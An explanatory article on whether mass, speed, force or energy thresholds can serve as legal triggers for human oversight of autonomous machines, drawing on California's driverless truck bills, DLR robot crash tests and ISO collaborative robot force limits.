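# Mass, speed, force and energy as triggers for mandatory human oversight of autonomous machines

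## What is a physical trigger for human oversight?

In 2023 and 2024, California legislators voted to require a human on board driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. He vetoed the first because he thought the state's existing rules were sufficient, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023).

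A *physical trigger* is a measurable physical condition that, once met, creates a legal duty to have a person oversee an autonomous machine, meaning one that works and makes decisions without human intervention in real time. California's legislators chose weight, but they could have chosen top speed, gripping force or impact energy. The machines include driverless trucks, drones, warehouse vehicles and robot arms that share a workbench with people. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that such machines can do immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual AI can, and they judge current robot regulations ill-suited to highly autonomous machines. A threshold in kilograms or joules looks like an easy way to fill this gap, but its usefulness depends on how closely the number corresponds to the harm a machine can do.

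### Proxy, trigger and safety limit

Lawmakers use a machine's weight as a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for what they care about, which is presumably whether the machine will hurt somebody. No inspector can measure that harm before it happens, but a vehicle's plate shows its gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR), the most that the manufacturer declares it may weigh when loaded. Safety statistics take a long time to gather, and a new model has none. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), an analysis of the second bill, put the American death rate at about one per 100 million miles driven and cited a RAND Corporation report that it may take decades to learn whether driverless vehicles do better.

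Proxies are also common outside transport. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give two examples. In ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Reaching that number presumably doesn't make a platform dangerous in itself, but regulators can count users, whereas they have no such count of "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off in which the quantities that track risk more closely are often harder to measure. They conclude that a crude proxy should trigger only a light, provisional duty, such as reporting, and that heavier duties need a better measure.

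A *safety limit* is a value that the machine must not exceed in use, whereas it may exceed a trigger as long as somebody then performs the required duty. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a limit from robotics research, under which a robot's kinetic energy must stay below the most that the body part it might hit can safely absorb. A robot that reaches such a limit must slow down, even if a person is supervising it. The same number can serve as a limit or a trigger. For years, California's motor vehicle regulator used 10,001 pounds as a limit, keeping driverless vehicles of that weight or more off public roads altogether. The 2024 bill, as summarised by CARB (2024), the state's air regulator, would have barred them only when no human safety operator was physically present, which would have made the same weight a trigger.

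The distinction affects what value to choose. A safety limit should be somewhere below the point at which people get hurt, while a trigger should be at the point where a supervisor starts to prevent enough harm to justify the effort of supervision. A lawmaker who copies a number from a robot safety standard into an oversight law assumes that these two points coincide, and there is no reason to expect that.

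### The physical quantities, and a scale for injuries

Six quantities cover nearly everything that a physical trigger could measure. (Legal texts mostly write "weight" where a physicist would write "mass".)

| Quantity | What it measures | Unit | An everyday figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | How much matter there is, and so how hard it is to set moving or stop | kilogram (kg) | A litre of water: 1 kg |
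| Speed | Distance covered per unit of time | metre per second (m/s) | A brisk walk: about 1.5 m/s |
| Force | A push or a pull | newton (N) | Holding up a litre of water: about 10 N |
| Pressure | Force divided by the area it acts on | newton per square centimetre (N/cm²) | Air in a car tyre: about 23 N/cm² |
| Kinetic energy | Energy of motion: half the mass times the speed squared | joule (J) | A 70 kg person walking briskly: about 80 J |
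| Power | Energy delivered per second | watt (W) | An electric kettle: about 2,000 W |

Of these quantities, only mass remains when a machine is parked. It has speed and kinetic energy only while moving, so a rule that uses them has to specify whether it means the highest value the machine can reach or the value at a given moment. Force and pressure on a body arise at contact and depend on what the machine touches and with which part. A push of 50 N through a flat pad of 50 cm² exerts a pressure of 1 N/cm², which a person would barely notice. The same push through the tip of a screwdriver, about 0.05 cm², exerts 1,000 N/cm². Power matters most when a machine keeps pushing, because most of the energy in a brief blow comes from the motion the machine already has.

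Testing whether any of these numbers tracks harm requires a measure of harm. The usual measure is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults* traces to a 1971 scheme for classifying traffic injuries. Its 2015 revision has more than 2,000 injury terms, sorted by body region and tissue damage. Each injury is scored as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximal). *Predictive Accuracy of Glasgow Coma Scale and Pupillary Data* gives examples for the head. A bruise, or a mild concussion without loss of consciousness, is AIS 1. A brief loss of consciousness or a minor skull fracture is AIS 2. Larger bleeds inside the skull and fractures that involve the brain are AIS 3 and can threaten life. AIS 6 is unsurvivable.

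The scale is ordinal, so AIS 4 is worse than AIS 2 but not twice as bad, and averages of AIS scores mean little. Each score grades the anatomy of a single injury. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* indicates that two patients with the same score can face different risks of death. Doctors can assign a score only after an injury, usually from a detailed review of the diagnostic records, so AIS can help check a trigger but can't serve as one.

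### Hazard and risk

In its proposal for new machinery rules, the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021) defined a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". Hazard in this sense is about what the machine could do. Risk brings in two further things: how often people are within its reach, and how often it goes wrong. As a rough formula,

risk = hazard × exposure × chance of failure.

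Suppose a driverless warehouse truck would break a person's leg if it hit them. If its controls fail once in 1,000 hours of running and somebody is in its path a tenth of the time, it will break one leg every 10,000 hours on average. In a hospital corridor where somebody is in its path nine-tenths of the time, the same truck, at the same weight, would break nine. A software update that made failures ten times rarer would reduce that to just under one, again without changing the truck's weight.

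A physical proxy can therefore measure only the hazard, at best. California's original reason for its weight cut-off concerned only hazard. The Assembly committee wrote that heavier vehicles are "capable of causing significantly more damage in a collision". How often a machine fails depends largely on things that can't be weighed. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, names the robot's software and whether the robot follows a program, decides for itself or obeys a human operator. Perlo and colleagues add badly specified goals, hardware faults and lack of understanding, as when a household robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

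Physical triggers can still be useful because risk is a product, so a very small hazard keeps the risk small whatever the other two factors are. A machine that cannot hurt anyone needs no supervisor, even if it fails often. A large hazard does not necessarily mean a large risk, since a heavy machine with reliable controls and nobody near it may be quite safe. Physical measures are therefore probably better at identifying machines that don't need human oversight than those that do. Even then, the measure must capture every way the machine can injure someone, which weight alone is unlikely to do.

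### Forms of human oversight

A trigger also has to specify what oversight it requires, because "human oversight" covers very different jobs. The vetoed 2024 bill would have required a person inside the vehicle who was trained to operate it and shut it off, and qualified for that type of vehicle. The Assembly committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes two remote jobs under California's rules. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives a stuck vehicle information, advice or a revised goal without driving it. A law could also require a person to approve each action before the machine carries it out.

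*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts such arrangements by the human's causal role. Where approval is required, the machine cannot act until a human gives it. Under live supervision, the machine runs by default and the human can interrupt it. The paper also recognises slower forms of correction, such as reviewing the logs every week to correct the machine's future behaviour, or setting its permitted limits in advance and revising them with experience. Its example is emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct at the time, although a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

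Baum and Laux use "human oversight" only for the switch, and only when the person is prepared for the task and able to step in. Under their definition, someone who clicks "approve" on everything is only a gate. They seem right about rubber-stamping, but a broader definition that includes approval is more useful for comparing triggers, because a legislature can require either a gate or a switch.

In both senses, the presence of a human is weak evidence that oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure whether the overseer notices trouble, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes and how well things recover, rather than just check for an approval button. European machinery law has moved partway towards treating supervision as a distinct function. CEN, the European standards body, lists "supervisor"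 and "supervisory function" among the definitions that the EU's new Machinery Regulation adds for autonomous mobile machinery. The regulation (available on EUR-Lex) also requires emergency stop devices to back up other safeguards, not replace them, so a person with an emergency stop button would not be enough to satisfy it.

### Five tests of a trigger

Heim and Koessler listed the features that make training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usable as a regulatory threshold. Most of their list also applies to machines, and the first four of these tests come from it.

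1. Does the proxy rise with harm? Machines with higher values should cause worse injuries, at least across the range that the rule covers.
2. Can anyone know the value before use? A declared weight passes. The speed at which a robot will one day strike somebody does not.
3. Is it cheap to check, preferably by an outsider who does not have to rely on the manufacturer's word?
4. Is it hard to game? Heim and Koessler think compute does well here, because a developer who cuts compute generally gets a less capable and so less risky model. The equivalent for machines is that a company should be unable to get under the line without making its product safer.
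5. Does it call for a form of oversight that helps?

A trigger can pass the other four tests and still fail the last one, which has no counterpart in their list. A rule might pick out exactly the right machines but assign each one an overseer who can't intervene. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives two reasons for concern: highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, and people who watch a reliable system for a long time gradually stop paying attention.

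Any trigger will also make mistakes, in two directions. A false alarm is a machine that the rule catches although a supervisor would achieve next to nothing. A miss is a machine that escapes the rule although a supervisor would have prevented injuries. Imagine a law that requires a supervisor for every autonomous machine of 500 kg or more, and four invented machines:

| | A supervisor would prevent injuries | A supervisor would prevent almost none |
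|---|---|---|
| **500 kg or more** | 2,000 kg driverless van in city traffic: rightly caught | 900 kg shelf carrier, creeping at 0.1 m/s in a locked hall: false alarm |
| **Under 500 kg** | 25 kg hedge-cutting robot with open blades in a public park: miss | 4 kg robot vacuum cleaner: rightly left alone |

The two mistakes harm different people. The shelf carrier's owner has to pay someone to oversee it for every hour it runs, and will complain. Leaving the hedge cutter without oversight adds no expense until it injures a passer-by, who had no say in the rule.

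Lawmakers can trade one mistake for the other by changing the weight threshold. Heim and Koessler note the same problem with compute, where a low threshold risks catching too much and a high one too little. Here, raising the threshold to 1,000 kg would exempt the shelf carrier, while lowering it to 20 kg would cover the hedge cutter. No threshold can do both, because the harmless shelf carrier is heavier than the hedge cutter. To separate them, the law would need a second condition, such as exposed blades or the presence of the public.

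## How much do mass and speed each add to an injury?

The 900 kg shelf carrier weighs 36 times as much as the hedge cutter, but at 0.1 m/s it has only 4.5 J of kinetic energy, roughly what a 1 kg bag of sugar has after a half-metre fall. Kinetic energy therefore seems a better proxy for injury than weight, because it accounts for speed. It can still mislead, because a person's body absorbs only part of the energy of the machine that hits it, and how much it absorbs depends mainly on whether the person can move away.

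### Two masses and a spring

Engineers usually model a blow as a collision between two masses with a spring between them, and the 2026 review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* works through this model for robots. The first mass, m₁, is the machine's effective mass at the point and in the direction of contact. For a robot arm, this changes with posture and is often far below the total mass, because much of the arm can keep moving when the hand stops. The second mass, m₂, is the effective mass of the body part that is hit. The spring represents the flesh and bone that deform between them, and its stiffness, k, is the force per metre of compression.

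Suppose the machine arrives at speed v and the person is standing still. (If the person is moving too, v is the speed of one relative to the other.) The spring starts to shorten, which slows the machine and pushes the body part forward. It goes on shortening for as long as the machine is the faster of the two, so the compression is greatest at the instant when both move at the same speed, u. If nothing else pushes on the pair during the blow, their total momentum stays the same:

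m₁v = (m₁ + m₂)u, so u = m₁v / (m₁ + m₂).

The kinetic energy before contact was ½m₁v². At greatest compression it is

½(m₁ + m₂)u² = ½m₁²v² / (m₁ + m₂).

The missing energy is now in the spring, and subtraction gives its amount:

transferred energy = ½m₁v² − ½m₁²v² / (m₁ + m₂) = ½ × [m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)] × v².

The expression in square brackets is the reduced mass, μ for short, so the transferred energy is half the reduced mass times the speed squared. The force follows from it. A spring with compression x stores ½kx² and pushes back with a force F = kx, which makes the stored energy F²/(2k). Setting this equal to ½μv² gives

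peak force = v × √(kμ).

Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the transferred energy and doubles the peak force.

Real tissue isn't a perfect spring, and some energy goes into friction. Older derivations also assume that the two bodies stay together after the impact. According to the review, this assumption is unnecessary because the load on the tissue peaks before any rebound begins. Leaving out the robot's motors, which may keep pushing, is a more serious omission. It makes little difference in a blow lasting a few thousandths of a second, but a great deal in a slow squeeze.

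### Why extra mass soon stops counting

The machine's mass affects the result only through the reduced mass, m₂ / (1 + m₂/m₁), where m₁ is the mass of the machine and m₂ is the mass of the body part. As the machine gets heavier, m₂/m₁ approaches zero and the reduced mass approaches m₂, so the transferred energy cannot exceed ½m₂v².

The formula gives the figures below for a head with an effective mass of 4 kg. The four machine masses are the effective masses of robots that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used in crash tests.

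| Machine's effective mass | Its kinetic energy at 2 m/s | Energy transferred to the head at 2 m/s | Energy transferred to the head at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 8 J | 4.0 J | 16 J |
| 12 kg | 24 J | 6.0 J | 24 J |
| 67 kg | 134 J | 7.5 J | 30 J |
| 1,870 kg | 3,740 J | 8.0 J | 32 J |

Increasing a machine's mass from 67 kg to 1,870 kg at the same speed multiplies its kinetic energy by 28 but adds only about 6% to the energy transferred to the head. The lightest machine at 4 m/s transfers twice as much energy as the heaviest at 2 m/s. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) calculated that an effective mass of about 17 kg produces 90% of the greatest possible force on a head. They compare this to a person colliding with a rigid wall. The wall's mass is effectively infinite, but nobody expects a collision with it at 2 m/s, a fast walk, to be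 deadly.

The machine mass above which extra mass adds little to the transferred energy depends on the body part. According to the review, the robot specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the thigh of a standing person an effective mass of 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because the leg cannot recoil. At that value, the same increase from 67 kg to 1,870 kg roughly doubles the transferred energy. A legislator therefore cannot set a single weight above which mass stops mattering for every body part, although for blows to the head that weight would be very low.

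### The DLR crash tests

Between 2007 and 2009, DLR researchers checked this reasoning with real robots. They first drove their own 14 kg lightweight arm into a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at up to 2 m/s at the crash-test centre of the German Automobile Club (ADAC). They then tested three industrial robots made by KUKA, weighing 54 kg, 235 kg and 2,350 kg. Certified crash tests were expensive, so for these they built a simplified dummy head that gave the same readings as the Hybrid III's.

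Their main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which car-safety engineers calculate from the acceleration of the head. For any time window from t₁ to t₂, in seconds, they take the average acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), raise it to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the window:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration)^2.5 over all windows.

DLR used a common version of the HIC that allows windows of up to 36 milliseconds. A steady 50 g for 5 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 88, while 100 g for the same time gives 500, because the criterion gives high accelerations much more weight. Two 2004 papers that introduced the HIC to robotics used m/s² for acceleration instead of g, which makes the result about 300 times too high. The DLR group published the correction in 2007.

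At speeds of up to 2 m/s, every robot's HIC was far below 650, the value at which the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP ends its best rating band. The 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots had almost the same HIC at equal speeds, despite the tenfold difference in mass. The 54 kg robot is not useful for this comparison because its tool sat on a safety flange that broke away on impact, so only 1.4 kg struck the head. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two heavier robots with a certified Hybrid III in *The "DLR Crash Report"* and again found that the HIC levelled off.

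Speed made much more difference. The 2,350 kg robot produced a HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s. Haddadin and colleagues converted these readings into a 1.2% and a 3.6% chance of an injury of AIS 3 or worse, so 28% more speed tripled the risk. In the spring model, acceleration is proportional to speed and the duration of the blow doesn't change, so HIC should grow with speed to the power 2.5. That predicts an 84% rise in HIC, close to the measured 82%.

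The HIC values were measured, and the percentages were calculated from them using a curve from the US road-safety agency NHTSA that was designed for car crashes. The DLR group thought this curve too coarse for mild injuries. More direct evidence comes from a volunteer who was uninjured after letting the lightweight arm strike their chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and their head at up to 1.5 m/s. This is reassuring about the 14 kg arm, but no volunteer tested the 2,350 kg robot this way.

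In the fast impacts tested, the force on the head peaked and faded within 6 to 10 milliseconds. The lightweight arm can sense a collision and react, but its reaction made no difference to the injury readings, even when a sensor at the point of contact triggered it almost at once. The motors couldn't take the energy out of the arm in time. Soft padding did help, as the spring model would suggest, because it lowers the stiffness of the contact, k. Cutting k to a quarter halves the peak force.

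### Broken faces and compressed chests

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) mainly measures brain injury, and car-safety researchers designed it to separate life-threatening blows from survivable ones. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s, faster than most robot arms can move. A blow from a robot can therefore get a very good HIC score and still break a person's nose.

The DLR group suspected as much when they saw contact forces of thousands of newtons in their tests, enough to break some bones of the face. They simulated blows to individual bones and found that a robot heavy enough to reach the force ceiling could break almost any facial or skull bone at 0.5 to 1 m/s. The exception was the forehead, which could withstand about 2 m/s. The spring formula gives a similar result for the upper jaw. Haddadin and colleagues put its stiffness at about 100,000 N/m and its breaking force at 660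 N. With a 4 kg head, the highest possible force at 1 m/s is √(100,000 × 4), or about 630 N, so the jaw would break at just over 1 m/s, which is slower than a brisk walk.

These fracture speeds are simulated and pessimistic, because the researchers used the stiffest bone values they could find. They estimated that their force limits were too cautious by a factor of about two. In their model, a forehead fractures at about 10 J. In drop tests with cadaver heads, fractures were unusual below 50 J, although another study recorded some at 37 J.

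*Collision Analysis and Safety Evaluation using a Collision Model* by Mansfeld and Haddadin suggests that the error depends on the robot. Their simulation of forehead impacts matched measurements for the 235 kg robot quite well, giving 5.13 kN in the fastest test, where the measured force was 5.01 kN. For the lightweight arm, the simulated forces were 3.5 to 5 times too high. If other bones behave like the forehead, the low fracture speeds are probably about right for heavy robots and too low for light ones.

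The evidence on milder injuries is generally weaker. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that energy thresholds for injury come mostly from cadavers, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are poor guides to how much energy slightly injures a living person. It does report one result that supports using energy as a proxy for injury. In laboratory tests, the energy needed to break skull bone varied less with the rate of loading than the peak force did.

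How much the fractures matter depends on what a law is meant to prevent, since many of them are not serious injuries. A legislature that wanted supervision only for machines that might kill could accept the HIC results, at least for the head, but one that wanted to prevent broken jaws could not.

The DLR group at first underestimated the risk of chest injury. In 2007, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger concluded in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that blunt blows to a free head or chest at typical robot speeds were "definitely not life-threatening", however massive the robot. The 2009 crash report extended the tests to higher speeds. At a little over 4 m/s, the 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots compressed the dummy's chest by a "potentially lethal" amount, even though nothing stood behind the dummy, while most head readings stayed low. At 2 m/s, the result for the heaviest robot was only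 just above the lowest injury band, so the earlier claim still holds for slow robots.

The spring model helps explain the difference. A trunk is much heavier than a head, so it absorbs more energy before it moves away, and it is softer, so the contact lasts longer. Haddadin and colleagues measured contact times of more than 150 milliseconds for the chest and about 5 milliseconds for the head.

The formula leaves out what a heavy machine does after the first blow. At 2 m/s the heaviest robot carries 3,740 J. A head that is free to move takes up 8 J of that, and nearly all the rest stays in the robot. In the tests the robot barely slowed down and bent the dummy's neck while the trunk lagged behind. Neck forces reached the worst injury band only above 4 m/s. A person may also fall or hit a wall. The researchers left these second impacts for later work, but they could well be the worst part of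 an accident with a machine that drives around among people.

### When the person cannot move away

Everything so far assumes that the body part can recoil. If a wall or a table holds it in place, it behaves as though it were infinitely heavy. The reduced mass, which can also be written as m₁ / (1 + m₁/m₂), then becomes m₁, and the transferred energy becomes ½m₁v², the whole of the machine's kinetic energy. The energy and peak force no longer level off as the machine's mass increases. The peak force, now v × √(km₁), keeps rising with the square root of that mass.

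Haddadin and colleagues simulated this case for their four robots at 2 m/s, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact. The table compares their results for the upper jaw with the forces the formula gives for a stiffness of 100,000 N/m.

| Robot's total weight | Effective mass | Force on clamped jaw, by the formula | Force on clamped jaw, simulated by DLR | Compression of clamped chest, simulated by DLR |
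|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.3 kN | 1.2 kN | 14 mm (AIS 0, no injury) |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 2.2 kN | 31 mm (AIS 0, no injury) |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.2 kN | 5.1 kN | about 66 mm (AIS 2) |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 27.3 kN | 23.6 kN | 228 to 245 mm (AIS 6) |

Nobody measured any of these values. The close match between the two columns of jaw forces shows that the simulation follows the same physics as the formula, but not whether real jaws do. The larger forces are also hypothetical because a jaw that breaks at 660 N will never bear 23.6 kN, and the simulation no longer applies once the bone breaks.

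Even so, clamped impacts clearly differ from free ones. At 2 m/s, the lightest robot leaves a clamped chest unhurt, while the heaviest crushes it by roughly its full depth, which is fatal. The jaw is more fragile, and all four robots would break it at 2 m/s. At 1 m/s, the lightest would narrowly avoid breaking it, with a force of 0.6 kN.

Clamping is also common in real accidents. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the United Auto Workers, an American union, in which most injuries from robots involved a trapped body part. In the second part of *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues presume that clamping accounts for many of the deaths caused by industrial robots, which often work in tight spaces.

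A person's escape may also be only partly blocked. When the DLR group obstructed the dummy's trunk with a low barrier and struck its head, raising the barrier from 80 mm to 160 mm almost doubled the compression force in the neck, from 670 N to 1,296 N. Other neck readings showed no clear pattern, so this is only weak evidence that injuries get worse as a person has less room to move away.

The right proxy for a trigger therefore depends partly on the surroundings. A weight threshold makes most sense for machines that can pin someone against something solid, such as a warehouse truck in a narrow aisle. In an open space, speed is a better guide than weight to the harm done by the first blow. Kinetic energy is an exact measure for a clamped person but overstates the danger of a heavy, slow machine to someone who can recoil. The review criticises some robot controllers for limiting the robot's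 energy as if every person had their back to a wall. A lawmaker who preferred to err on the side of safety might accept that overstatement, but the trigger would then cover many machines like the shelf carrier.

### A slow push from a nearly straight arm

A light robot that is barely moving can also injure a clamped person, because of leverage. When an arm with a motor at the elbow presses its hand straight outwards from the shoulder, the force it can exert is the motor's torque (its turning force) divided by the distance between the elbow and the straight line from shoulder to hand. As the arm straightens, that distance shrinks towards zero, so the possible force grows without limit.

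Suppose a robot arm has an elbow motor that can exert 200 newton-metres. When the elbow is 35 cm from the straight line between shoulder and hand, the hand can push with about 570 N. At 4 cm it can push with 5,000 N, and at 1 cm with 20,000 N, the weight of about two tonnes. The motor's torque is the same in each case, but the force increases because near full stretch a large turn of the elbow moves the hand outwards very little. People use the same effect when they lock a folding table leg by pushing its hinge straight.

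Roboticists call the fully stretched position a singularity. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that if the lightweight arm were perfectly rigid and passed through this position while pressing on a head that could not move, it could break the upper jaw when contact began more than 27 cm short of full stretch. The HIC would not indicate this danger, because the head hardly accelerates. The robot's weight, speed and kinetic energy would not indicate it either.

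Tests with a real arm gave less alarming results. Haddadin and colleagues drove the lightweight arm through full stretch against a clamped dummy, and neither the head nor the chest readings exceeded their limits. The greatest chest compression was 11.95 mm, with contact 75 mm short of full stretch. This was more than twice the compression the same arm caused in fast blows to an unclamped chest. When contact was closer to full stretch, the chest gave way enough to let the arm pass. When it was further from full stretch, the arm had less leverage and its motors reached their maximum torque, which triggered a safety stop.

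Sensing works much better here than in a fast collision because the force builds up gradually. In the calculation for a rigid arm, collision detection shrank the dangerous zone from 27 cm to about 2 cm, and in the dummy tests it clearly reduced the force on the chest. A slow arm may therefore need no supervisor for this hazard if its software can detect resistance and back off, but might need one without that software, even at the same weight and speed.

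## How do collaborative robot standards set force and speed limits?

Engineers who install a robot arm beside a worker, without a fence, must first decide how hard the arm may hit or squeeze that worker. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) use data on pain and injury to set a maximum force, then use that force to set a maximum speed. These are safety limits rather than triggers for human oversight, but a legislator who wanted a trigger in newtons or metres per second would probably still look here first, because the standards closely link a machine's motion to its effect on the body.

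### From three numbers to a table of body regions

Part 1 of ISO's main robot standard, ISO 10218, covers the robot on its own, and part 2 covers the finished installation with its tools, workpieces and safeguards. An early edition of part 1, ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), allowed a person to share the robot's workspace if the robot kept within any one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 m/s, a power of 80 W or a force of 150 N. The limits were the same for every part of the body the robot might touch.

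Ten years later, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a supplement better known as ISO/TS 15066, gave separate limits for 12 regions of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains the limits for force and pressure. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the stiffness and effective mass that ISO assigns to each region. Seven of the 12 regions show how much the values vary:

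| Body region | Pressure limit, slow pressing | Force limit, slow pressing | Force limit, brief blow | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 N/cm² | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Neck (sides and nape) | 140–210 N/cm² | 150 N | 300 N | 50 N/mm | 1.2 kg |
| Chest | 120–170 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
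| Abdomen | 140 N/cm² | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 N/cm² | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |

The old force limit of 150 N was more than twice the new limit for a face, but only about two-thirds of the new limit for a thigh. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the old speed limit of 0.25 m/s is too fast near a face and needlessly slow near a chest, because ISO's current method lets the robot approach a face at up to 0.14 m/s and a chest at up to 0.63 m/s.

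ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of part 2, incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the body-region limits went into Annex M unchanged. ISO labels this annex "informative", meaning it offers guidance. The annex on how far a robot must stay from people is "normative", so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. A law that made the body-region limits compulsory would go further than ISO does.

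The 2025 text also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO now uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings, because nobody can test an arm for safe contact without knowing what it will hold and where it will move. The same arm might carry a hot metal bolt or a box of paper tissues. According to the review, firms that think a "cobot" is safe by design may also neglect other precautions. The limits are awkward to use as a trigger for oversight because compliance depends on the whole application. A regulator can read a robot's weight from its plate, but not whether an installation keeps within 140 N.

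### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study commissioned by DGUV and reported in 2014. The researchers pressed a probe slowly against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the readings. If "third quartile" has its usual meaning here, about three-quarters of the readings were at or below the limit, so a robot pressing at the limit would cause most people at least slight pain.

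The force limits have a different origin. DGUV says its research institute derived them from 180 publications, and that they mark the onset of injuries below AIS 1, the lowest grade on the injury scale. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* lists swelling and small bruises as examples of where injury begins. The table therefore uses the start of pain as its standard for pressure and the start of very slight injury as its standard for force.

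Both sets of limits apply to slow pressing. For a brief blow from which the body part can recoil, ISO doubles them, except on the head and face. DGUV traces the doubling to two older papers, a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance and one by Mewes and Mauser on limiting forces at crushing points. The literature gave factors of at least two and usually more, so ISO cautiously chose the lowest. This is weak evidence for a number that applies to ten body regions as different as a finger and a thigh. DGUV described the factors as "estimated" and commissioned further research.

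In two projects with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation, DGUV's researchers used actual impacts to determine force and pressure limits for blunt and semi-sharp blows. Standards committees can check the old limits and the factor of two against these measurements. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* cites three further studies. Park and colleagues (2019) examined how contact area affects pain in a collision. Han and colleagues distinguished the onset of pain from the most pain that people could bear (2022), and later measured force thresholds in controlled impacts (2024). According to the review, such thresholds suit moving robots better than ISO's because they come from collisions and describe how people differ.

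ISO began revising its specification in June 2025. *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, lists the new document as ISO 15066-1. The new title refers to contact with "robots or moving machine parts", which suggests a wider scope. DGUV has submitted its impact results to the committees. The 2016 text said that readers should expect its values to change, so a statute that copied the present table could soon be out of date.

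ISO's 2025 standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover the driving of mobile platforms. Widening that scope would not by itself make the limits suitable for public places, because the Mainz volunteers were all adults. A lawmaker who applied the chest limit to a delivery robot would be relying on it for children and frail people, whom the Mainz tests did not include.

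### Turning a force into a speed

ISO uses the spring model of a collision to turn a force limit into a speed limit. Rearranged, the model's formula for peak force gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(kμ),

where F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body region and μ the reduced mass.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg might bump into somebody's chest. The table gives a force limit of 280 N for a brief blow, an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. The calculation has two steps:

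1. The reduced mass is 10 × 40 / (10 + 40) = 8 kg.
2. The highest speed is 280 / √(25,000 × 8) = 280 / 447, or about 0.63 m/s.

For a machine with an effective mass of 1,000 kg, the reduced mass is 38.5 kg and the highest permitted speed is 280 / 981, or about 0.29 m/s. Increasing the mass a hundredfold therefore only roughly halves the permitted speed, and an infinitely heavy machine could still move at 0.28 m/s.

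If there is a wall behind the person, the calculation uses the machine's whole mass, and the 1,000 kg machine may move at only 280 / √(25,000 × 1,000), or about 0.06 m/s. This speed is based on the 280 N limit for a brief impact. If the machine keeps pressing, the limit is 140 N, which halves the allowed speed.

| Machine's effective mass | Chest free to recoil, 280 N | Kinetic energy at that speed | Chest against a wall, 280 N | Chest against a wall, 140 N |
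|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.56 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 100 kg | 0.33 m/s | 5.5 J | 0.18 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| 1,000 kg | 0.29 m/s | 41 J | 0.06 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

ISO's method limits the energy transferred to the body rather than the machine's kinetic energy. In open space, the heaviest machine is allowed to carry about 20 times as much kinetic energy as the lightest, but both transfer the same amount to the chest, F²/(2k), or about 1.6 J.

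The 900 kg shelf carrier moving at 0.1 m/s would meet the chest limit in an open hall. If it pinned someone against a rack, the force calculated from the formula would be about 470 N, more than three times the clamping limit.

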